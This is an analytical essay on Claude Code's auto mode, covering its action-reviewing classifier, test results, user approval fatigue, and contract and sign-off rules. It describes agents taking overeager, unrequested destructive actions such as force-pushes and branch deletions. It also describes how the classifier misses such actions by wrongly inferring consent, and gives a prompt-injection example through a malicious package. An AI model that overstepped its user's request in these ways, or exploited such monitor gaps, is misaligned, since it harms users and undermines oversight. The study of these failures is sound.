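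This description applies to the review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now checks the actions as part of the session's ordinary traffic with the model.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and reported the errors after the first stage and after both.

| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
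|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

At a rate of 0.4%, the classifier would wrongly stop about 40 in 10,000 harmless actions. Most users would hardly notice, since Claude usually only has to try again after a wrong block.

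Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most informative of the three because Claude had really tried to take these actions. But there were only 52 cases, of which 17% is about nine, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do better or worse on those.

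Most of the misses come from the second stage, in which the model reasons about what the user wanted. This is the step that most resembles careful human review. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. The second stage released another 10% or so of them that the first had flagged, and these make up about 60% of all the misses. For the data leaks, the share is about two-thirds. The second stage is still useful, because without it the classifier would stop about 850 harmless actions in 10,000 instead of 40, and users might well turn it off.

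### Approvals the user never gave

When Anthropic examined the misses, it found that the classifier had usually identified the action, such as a force-push or a deletion, as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of changes proposed for the shared code), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the next.

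Suppose the developer tells Claude at ten o'clock to delete a branch called "login-test" from the server. At noon, Claude proposes to delete six other branches, and the classifier allows the command because she has already approved a branch deletion that day. Its approval rests on a false inference that she wants these branches deleted, not on a finding that deleting them is harmless.

This is a problem for the own-approval principle because it makes the approval circular. The classifier approves deleting the six branches because it infers that the user approved, and the principle then treats the user as having approved because the classifier did, so nobody has agreed to the deletion. When a reviewer instead mistakes a dangerous command for a safe one, the user who adopts its approval at least adopts a judgment about the command.

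She may still have to answer for the outcome, but she shouldn't say that she authorised the deletion. She will be strongly tempted to, because the record contains her own message about deleting a branch, followed by an approval. A colleague reading it could easily make the same mistake as the classifier, and she would confirm that mistake by accepting the approval as hers.

Under Anthropic's current published rules, a general request authorises no particular dangerous action, and an approval covers one action only. A user who relies on those rules can expect auto mode to block a dangerous command based only on a vague remark. If the classifier allows the command, it has failed to apply the rule she was relying on. She still bears some responsibility for being vague, as people who give an assistant unclear instructions usually do, particularly if she knows how auto mode works and can't be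 bothered to be specific.

The practical precaution is to rely less on the user's consent. Nothing the user says can lift a hard block. If she wants to send the company's code to an outside address, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, and then the decision is hers. Organizations can also add their own hard blocks. A team that can't risk losing a release branch would do better to add one against deleting it than to rely on everyone wording their requests carefully.

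False consent can also arise when Claude hands part of a job to another agent. The second agent receives Claude's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so everything in it looks like the user's order. Anthropic has the classifier check the task before the handover, then each action, and then the finished work. The first check matters most for consent because it is still clear then that the idea came from Claude.

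Anthropic reported that, as of the spring, it had found no wording of the classifier's instructions that fixed these errors without doing more harm than good.

### Newer figures

The March figures describe an older classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a push goes to a public destination. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains newer results from different tests, but none of them repeats the test on the 52 overeager actions or measures mistakes about consent separately.

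In the test with 1,053 people, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the people did. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found that the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt-injection attacks against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test and ran the Apollo test as a joint pilot. OpenAI updated Auto-review after the comparison.

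Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The other newer tests didn't use real work. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. They may choose manual approval when the work is risky, which would lead to more harm in those sessions even if they reviewed well. A model also graded the sessions, including how explicitly the user had asked for an action, which is close to the judgment the classifier gets wrong.

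### Careful review and typical review

In the spring, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, it wrote that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure tested. These statements are consistent because the first compares auto mode with someone who reads each command and thinks about it, while the second compares it with the average user, who approves nearly every prompt.

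A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions is better than a person who misses half of them and worse than one who misses 5%. Anthropic made a similar point in the spring, when it called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks and "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. In the August announcement, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

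A careful person has an advantage over the classifier on the errors that auto mode makes most often. The developer knows what she meant by "clean up the PR", so if she reads "force-push" in a permission prompt, she can tell at once whether she wanted that, while the classifier has to infer it from a few messages. She loses this advantage if she clicks yes without reading.

So the choice depends on how carefully a user would actually review the task, and some of Anthropic's customers decide case by case. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the business-software company Gusto, turns off auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but turns it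 off when Claude reviews a pull request for him. Evan Magnussen, at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

Anthropic published these customer stories to promote the feature, so they are weak evidence of how most people behave. But Zhou and Magnussen, who otherwise rely on the classifier all day, both personally handle any action that a colleague would take as coming from them.

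### From research preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it generally available on 10 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic unchains Claude Code with auto mode* (2026) called it strange that Anthropic hadn't explained how the safeguards distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Anthropic later explained most of this in an engineering account. At launch, it also recommended using auto mode in environments isolated from important systems.

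On 14 August, less than five months after the preview began, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. Enterprise customers and developers who pay for Claude through the API still had to switch it on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, on the same plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organizations.

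According to Anthropic, from version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor in auto mode on every plan, now including Enterprise, and also when a company gets Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In late September, Enterprise sessions still started in Manual mode, which asks before most actions. Version 2.1.283 was out by 12 November, since Soldani (2026) had by then checked *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against the later version 2.1.322.

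Sessions still start in Manual mode in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and in unattended runs for which nobody has chosen a mode. In an unattended run, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or program set up beforehand approves it. Administrators can also choose a different default or remove auto mode. Soldani advises organizations to decide which mode each group of staff starts in, and who may change it, before they decide anything else about the tool.

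An Enterprise developer with a current version may therefore be working in auto mode by default, because her employer never changed the setting. Claude Code shows her a notice with a link to the documentation when it first starts, but she can begin work whether or not she reads it. By contrast, people who want to turn off permission checks entirely must accept responsibility, in a warning dialog, for what the agent does without those checks. If they decline, Claude Code closes.

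## The test that compared 1,053 people with an automated reviewer

Anthropic's spring tests measured how often the classifier made mistakes, but not how often the people it would replace did. Anthropic published an error rate for people in August, in the announcement that made auto mode the default.

### One planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment created for the study, so none of the code was their own. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

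The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Fatigue probably explains much of the decline. But testers who approve commands immediately also get through more prompts, so the people who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session.

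### Where people and auto mode disagreed

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. If testers blocked 143 commands in total, auto mode also blocked 137 of those, and neither blocked the remaining 110 commands (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
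| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As far as the testers could tell, none of these commands would run without their click, so a human was in the loop every time. They approved 910 of the commands and stopped about one in seven. The objection that auto mode removes human oversight is therefore weak for people who answer prompts the way these testers did, because they provide little effective oversight to begin with.

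A cautious company might want the classifier to review each command first and a person to confirm whatever it allows. The table gives a rough idea of what the person would add. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 6 of those, or about 5%. Together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. The person would have to answer nearly as many prompts as before to catch those six, because the classifier allows almost everything.

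The 5% is also lower than one would expect if people and the classifier made their mistakes independently. The testers would then have caught about 16 of the 116 (13.6%). If the 1,053 cases were independent, the probability of catching six or fewer would be under 1%. The likely reason for the low result is that some commands look harmless to everyone. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used, and if there were only a few, the result may reflect one or two of them more than people in general.

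Real dangerous commands can be harder to spot than planted ones. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, imagines a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before it runs the tests. The command, `uvx fetch-model-files .`, would send the attacker all the available data. Willison isn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this, and a person who saw the command in a prompt would also have little reason to refuse it.

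Unlike the testers, a person confirming a classifier's approvals would know that the classifier had approved the actions. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on older kinds of automation, which found that people may defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves. Even the 5% figure may therefore be optimistic.

Having the classifier check a person's approvals would add far more protection than having a person check the classifier's. Of the 910 dangerous commands that the testers approved, auto mode blocked 800, or 88%. A developer who wants to keep answering prompts would therefore benefit from having a classifier check her answers.

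Claude Code lets a user approve an action that the classifier has blocked. These overrides can be risky, since the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands the classifier blocked. A user who opens the list of recent blocks knows that something looked dangerous, so she should do better than the testers did. But if she approves the blocked actions as casually as they did, she loses most of the classifier's protection.

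The comparison is reassuring for the principle that users should treat the reviewer's approvals as their own. Out of 100 such commands, a user who answers prompts like the average tester would approve about 86 and be responsible for them. With auto mode on, she would be responsible for about 11.

### How far the result applies to real users

The testers had no stake in the code, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a developer who would have to explain a wrongly deleted branch to her team and perhaps to a customer. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, or it may have made them less careful because they assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

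It is also unclear how many of the participants could recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text of its announcement but "paid developers" in the chart caption that Willison quotes. A professional tester may mostly click through apps and rarely see a shell command.

Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% average doesn't show how much testers differed. Perhaps everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven. Or perhaps 143 testers read every prompt and would catch nearly every dangerous command, while the other 910 read nothing. In the first case, hardly anyone should prefer their own approvals to the classifier's, but in the second, about one in seven should. Planting several commands per tester would have settled this, although testers who noticed one would then have looked out for the next.

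The choice of commands also favoured the classifier. The commands were clearly dangerous no matter who had asked for them, while auto mode typically errs by misjudging what the user has agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported in the spring. A tester in an invented project also lacks the private knowledge that might let the developer save her customer's branch.

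Anthropic ran the study to support a decision about its own product, and the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or describe the testers' experience. Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the test. Willison finds the conclusion easy to believe because "confirmation fatigue is real", though he notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. He asks for independent confirmation only of the prompt-injection results.

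### People who did better

The nearest thing to an independent comparison gives a much higher figure for people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

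Several differences could explain why the participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. They answered 18 prompts in about 11 minutes, so they had less time to get tired. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so refusing was often the right answer. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. This suggests that the 13.6% reflects Claude Code's prompts as much as the people who answer them.

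The two rates measure slightly different things, however. Most of Yan's actions were milder than a command that wrecks a computer, and approving one wasn't always a mistake. Of the people who saw every prompt, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

Yan also tested whether people do better when a model handles the easy cases. For another group, a model had already allowed 8 of the actions and referred the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that were out of bounds. Although most of the prompts these people saw deserved a refusal, they blocked only 53.9% of the out-of-bounds actions. The difference between the two groups is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. The prompts didn't include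 the model's reason for referring the action. A reviewer that gives its reasons, as Auto-review does when it denies a request, might help people more.

A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They did worst, even though they had thought about the risks in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when the assistant did ask about an out-of-bounds action, they approved it 67% of the time. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, so the comparison isn't purely random. Still, a user who wants to exercise her judgment through the settings has to write rules that allow or forbid actions outright.

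### What users approve at work

Anthropic says people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. In the spring, it reported 93%. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts. In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review approved 713 of 720 requests (99%).

Anthropic's figure for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before it starts work, so the same users do push back when they see the work described as a whole. Part of the difference must come from the plans themselves, since a user may reject a plan because she wants another design, but she usually has no reason to object to a command that lists files. Still, the contrast makes it harder to believe that people trust whatever Claude proposes.

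At the end of their sessions, after 50 prompts, testers refused a clearly dangerous command about 5% of the time, not much more often than Claude Code's users reject prompts of any kind (3%). The comparison is rough because the two groups are different people doing different work, but it is consistent with testers no longer distinguishing between one prompt and the next.

The prompts are partly to blame. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while more informative formats, such as a preview of the changed lines, accompany file edits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A developer could read that prompt carefully and still not know what she was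 approving. Of the 290 incident reports in that paper, 31 involved a prompt with too little information, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

By June 2026, 49.5% of people who actively used Claude Code on the command line had also written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one if these are shares of all active users, or about half had if they are shares of the people with rules. Either way, OpenAI's complaint about overly broad rules applies to many of Anthropic's customers too.

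The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. No human was checking the commands these choices covered, so auto mode couldn't take away a human check on them.

### Careful people who don't read prompts

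A survey of 203 developers suggests that people who approve agent actions carelessly are not careless in general. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among everyone else, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

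This makes some sense, because code stays in the project, where colleagues will read it and the developer may have to fix it later, whereas a command runs once and its effects may never show up in the code. But a team can't infer from a developer's thorough code reviews that she also reads the commands.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. Reminding staff to be careful after an incident probably won't make them review actions much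 more closely.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without looking. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful people are more likely to inspect diffs.

All these answers are self-reported, and people may not notice how little they read. The sample isn't representative, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished the survey implausibly fast.

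Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that permission decisions depend on the risk of the action, its fit with the task, where the agent is running, time pressure and trust. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because someone who keeps approving may just be tired.

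This warning also applies to automated reviewers. Auto mode's classifier has sometimes treated an earlier approval as permission for a later action. If the developer approved the earlier branch deletion without reading it, the classifier is inferring her wishes from an approval that isn't evidence of them.

### Harm in flagged sessions

The controlled test measured how people and the classifier respond to a planted command, but not how much harm results in practice. Anthropic's only evidence on that harm is its comparison of flagged sessions, in which 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

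The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. The model that graded them scored the severity of harm from 0 (fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company). "Serious" means a score of 7 or more, such as for deleting rows from a production database. Manual sessions did worse at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

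Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets a session flagged. Suppose serious harm happened in 63 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. This could happen if a blocked attempt at something dangerous also gets a session flagged, because auto mode's total would then include many harmless sessions. If the systems instead flag auto mode sessions less readily, auto mode is safer than the figures suggest. Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed to determine which is the case.

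Users' choice of mode could have a similar effect. Suppose that, in either mode, 10% of flagged sessions with risky work and 2% of those with routine work end in serious harm. The shares would again be 6.3% and 2.4% if risky work made up 54% of the manual sessions and 5% of the auto mode sessions. Some users sort their work this way, including the engineer at Gusto who turns off auto mode for production infrastructure. But at these assumed rates, the sorting would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap, so it seems more likely that it explains only part.

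A manual session may also contain commands that nobody approved by hand, because a broad allow-rule let them through. The 6.3% could include harm from prompts that people answered badly and harm from commands that ran without a prompt. Both can happen in manual mode as people actually use it, but only the first kind of harm is evidence about human judgment.

On 14 August, Anthropic switched many people who hadn't chosen a mode to auto mode, while Enterprise sessions stayed in Manual mode for some weeks longer. Anthropic presumably has the data to compare the change in serious harm across all sessions on the switched plans with the change on Enterprise plans. That would be a better comparison because it would depend much less on who prefers which mode.

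### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users may approve so much because they supervise in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses data from before auto mode existed, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

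The interruptions show that somebody was watching at least some of the time, but not that the watching prevented harm. People most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have stopped something dangerous, but danger isn't among the common reasons that Anthropic lists. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

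The people with 750 sessions are those who kept using Claude Code, so they may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. Watching is also hard to sustain when turns run long. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

Psychologists and engineers encountered this problem long before coding agents existed. Dissanayake and colleagues trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the idea that when a machine takes over routine work, the person becomes a supervisor and gets less of the practice needed to step in when the machine fails. Later studies found that people monitor a system less closely when it is reliable. People may therefore supervise a better agent less attentively. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed reported not looking at much of what an agent was doing "unless it is not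 working".

Their experiment with 36 programmers shows why that is risky. Each participant worked on Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that the available checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

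The experiment was about code, but a mistaken branch deletion is also a silent failure. The command succeeds, the server reports that the six branches are gone, and no test fails, so a developer who reads the log will see no sign of trouble. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said that they logged or audited their agents' actions, so few have a log to check.

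## Supplier contracts and open-source sign-off rules

Anthropic's consumer terms and OpenAI's terms for individuals make the user responsible for what the agent does, whoever approved it. A developer who reads neither the prompts nor the log has still agreed to this. Neither company's terms mention an automated reviewer or tell users to treat its approvals as their own, but the result is close to the same.

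### Responsible for "all Actions"

According to Anthropic, its consumer terms cover Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, while its commercial terms cover the Team and Enterprise plans and the API. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) predates auto mode. It took effect on 8 October 2025 and still carried that date on 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents.

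The terms define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, based on her inputs, "such as software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". The central sentence is "You are responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions." Deleting six branches from a server is an Action, so the developer is responsible for it whether she approved the command, the classifier approved it or an old rule allowed it.

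The contract goes further than the own-approval principle because it also makes the developer responsible for edits in the project folder that no reviewer sees. It doesn't treat her as having approved anything. Her responsibility doesn't depend on whether she consented to the particular deletion, so it can't be based on consent that the classifier wrongly inferred.

If Claude follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, she could argue from the definition that the resulting Action was based on the attacker's text, not her inputs. But the terms also make her responsible for all activity under her account, so this argument probably wouldn't help her much against Anthropic.

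Under the same terms, she uses Actions "solely at [her] own risk". Anthropic disclaims liability for damages and, as far as the law permits, limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and what she paid in the previous six months. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 for the customer's lost branch. She also agrees to indemnify Anthropic for claims that arise from her use of Actions. If the customer sued Anthropic over the branch, she could have to cover Anthropic's losses and legal costs, and the terms put no cap on that amount.

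A separate version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) applies to consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. It has the same clause on Actions, but it preserves consumers' statutory rights and doesn't make them indemnify the company. It also forbids business use and excludes liability for lost business. This version therefore doesn't protect a developer with a team and a customer, even if she pays for the Pro plan herself.

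### OpenAI's terms and the terms for businesses

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the main contract for individuals, make the user responsible for both input and output. The user must evaluate output before using or sharing it, "including using human review as appropriate". The terms have no clause on an agent's actions, but OpenAI added one to its separate service terms, a change ConductAtlas dates to 30 September 2026.

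A new section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) covers "dots", which are autonomous agents, and "related agentic features". It states, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". The user must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and "reviewing actions and communications".

This is the closest either company's terms come to the own-approval principle, since they make the user responsible for the outcome and require her to take care. But it is unclear whether an automated reviewer's check can count as her "reviewing actions". The more natural reading is that she has to do some of the reviewing herself, because the clause lists it among her duties, though a user could argue that turning on Auto-review is appropriate oversight for a routine task. It is also unclear whether Codex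 is a "related agentic feature". The clause that names Codex covers only the licences that may apply to the code it generates.

OpenAI is more specific about purchases, requiring the user to give the agent appropriate guidance, monitor her accounts and promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment provider. She therefore exercises judgment before and after a purchase, but the clause doesn't require her to approve each one.

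| | Anthropic, consumers | Anthropic, EEA and Swiss consumers | OpenAI, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| User answers for | Inputs and all Actions | Inputs and all Actions | Inputs and outputs; actions of dots and related features |
| Checking by the user | Confirm outputs and Actions independently before relying on them | Same | Evaluate output before use; oversee agents as the task requires |
| Cap on the company's liability | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
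| User indemnifies the company | Yes | No | Only if the user is a business |

Businesses get different terms, which aren't always more generous. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement its commercial contract, limit its liability for beta and preview services to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. Auto mode was a research preview on the Team plan from March until July, so this limit presumably applied to any company that relied on its classifier in those months.

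OpenAI indemnifies API and Enterprise customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. The section on agents contains no similar promise about harmful actions. A supplier could offer one by covering the loss when its reviewer approves something the supplier's published policy forbids, provided the user had left the reviewer on. That would give the supplier a financial reason to lower the reviewer's miss rate, though it might be expensive at miss rates of around 10%.

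### Confirming an action that has already run

In its consumer terms, Anthropic tells users not to rely on Actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". Its security page for Claude Code is more specific: "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". That sentence was still on the page on 24 August, ten days after auto mode became the default for many users.

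Both instructions make sense in Manual mode, where Claude Code shows the developer a command and she reads it before approving it. In auto mode, she usually gives no approval and can hardly read each command before the classifier decides. The sentence on the security page therefore probably applies only to the prompts that still reach her, which leaves her with no instruction to review the other commands.

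The contract is easier to reconcile with auto mode because it doesn't specify when the user has to confirm. She can check an edited file an hour later and still fix it. The word "accuracy" fits answers better than actions, since a person can check a figure before using it, while a deletion takes effect whether or not anyone relies on it.

The contract and the default setting conflict only over actions that are hard to undo, because the default removes the prompt where most users could have confirmed them in time.

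### The supplier's reply

Anthropic can reply that the user chooses the mode and that it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes. In March, Anthropic described asking before every file write and shell command as "a safe default", and a user who agrees can switch back to it unless her employer has restricted the modes. She can also stay in auto mode and write a rule so that she is still asked before selected commands. A user who answers prompts the way Anthropic's testers did would stop far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier does.

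This is a good reply for a developer who read about auto mode and turned it on. It is weaker for some of the people whose default changed in August. Anthropic left pinned defaults alone and announced that users who had set a different default might get a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch, so those users had already made a choice or were offered one. Users who had never touched the setting found their next session running in auto mode.

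Her contract and her formal legal position stayed the same. If she signed up in November 2025, she accepted responsibility for all Actions at a time when Claude Code by default asked her before it ran a command. Since August, the same sentence has covered commands that nobody showed her, so she has lost one opportunity to prevent damage she is responsible for. The change required no new agreement because the consumer terms allow Anthropic to modify its services without notice.

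Anthropic was more careful with Enterprise and API customers, for whom it kept auto mode optional at first, "giving admins time to review the change". That was sensible, but a freelancer on the Pro plan also needs time to review the change, and she has no administrator to do it for her.

The advice to review high-stakes changes also assumes that the user can tell in advance which changes those are. She can do this for a planned database migration and switch to Manual mode before it starts. But "clean up old branches" sounds like housekeeping, and she would have to see the command to know that Claude means to delete them from the shared server. She would have seen it in Manual mode's prompt, but in auto mode she finds out beforehand only if the classifier blocks the command or she has already written a rule for `git push`.

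The new default may well be safer for the average user, but it gives Anthropic little basis for claiming that she chose to rely on the classifier. Anthropic would have had a better basis if it had asked every user once, as it planned to do for some users who had set a different default. Many people would have clicked yes without reading, but they would at least have known they had a choice.

### What a signature on a kernel patch asserts

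Some software projects require the person who takes responsibility for AI-written work to have reviewed it. The best-known example is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Contributors email proposed changes, called patches, to the maintainers of each part of the code. Each patch includes a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. By adding this line, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement in which, according to the website Halfbuilt, a human attests that they have the right to submit the code.

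The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify what the tag attests. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it meets the licensing requirements, add her own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. Responsibility therefore falls on the person who was required to review the code, whereas Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible whether or not she confirmed anything.

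An automated approval can't replace this signature, partly because the signature is a statement about the signer. A contributor's right to submit code may depend on whether her employer owns it, or whether she copied it from a project with an incompatible licence. A model that knew these facts might judge them correctly, but it would be giving an opinion about her rights, with no right of its own to assert.

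The signature also lets other people hold the signer accountable for the statement. If the statement is false, the maintainers can ask her to explain and refuse her next patch. A reviewing model has no standing in the project to lose if it wrongly allows a command.

When Auto-review or auto mode's classifier allows the deletion of six branches, it has judged only that, from what it could read, the command fits the user's request and breaks no rule in its policy. A developer can't rely on that approval to sign a statement that the branches were safe to delete, because neither she nor the reviewer checked whether anyone still needed them.

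Human sign-off doesn't guarantee review either, since a contributor can sign code she hasn't read and a maintainer may have no way to tell. But the sign-off rule makes this a breach of the project's policy, recorded under her name. Suppliers' contracts have no equivalent. OpenAI forbids users from claiming that output was human-generated when it wasn't, but a developer doesn't break that rule by telling her team that she reviewed something only a model reviewed.

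The kernel's policy also requires an AI assistant that finds a bug to write a fix and to try to create a reproducer, a test that makes the bug appear. If the assistant can't produce the reproducer or test the fix, it must disclose that explicitly because, according to the policy, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. The assistant then leaves the result to the person reporting the bug and "must never send anything itself".

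In September 2026, the Linux kernel policy also called for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line if an AI tool had helped. By November, the documentation site no longer included that section. The "Assisted-by" line recorded the tool's part in the work, while the sign-off line named the person responsible for it. A log of agent actions could separate these in the same way. An entry for the branch deletion might record that Auto-review approved the command and that the developer is responsible for it, without implying that she saw it.

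Applying the kernel's rule to every command would be a mistake. A patch changes nothing in the kernel until a maintainer accepts it, so spending an hour reading it does little harm. An agent may run hundreds of commands in a day, and a developer who had to sign each one would soon sign without reading. The rule is better suited to the moment when work leaves the developer's machine and other people start to rely on it. For example, when the agent needs to delete branches from a shared server, a team could let it write the command and require the developer to run it.

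### GitHub and the merge button

The code-hosting company GitHub also holds a person accountable for code that a model partly wrote. Its *Code review in the age of AI* names the developer who hits "Merge", the button that adds a pull request to the shared code. It applies the same principle one step earlier: "Once you commit code, you're responsible for it." GitHub includes in that responsibility understanding what the code does and making sure it fits the rest of the project.

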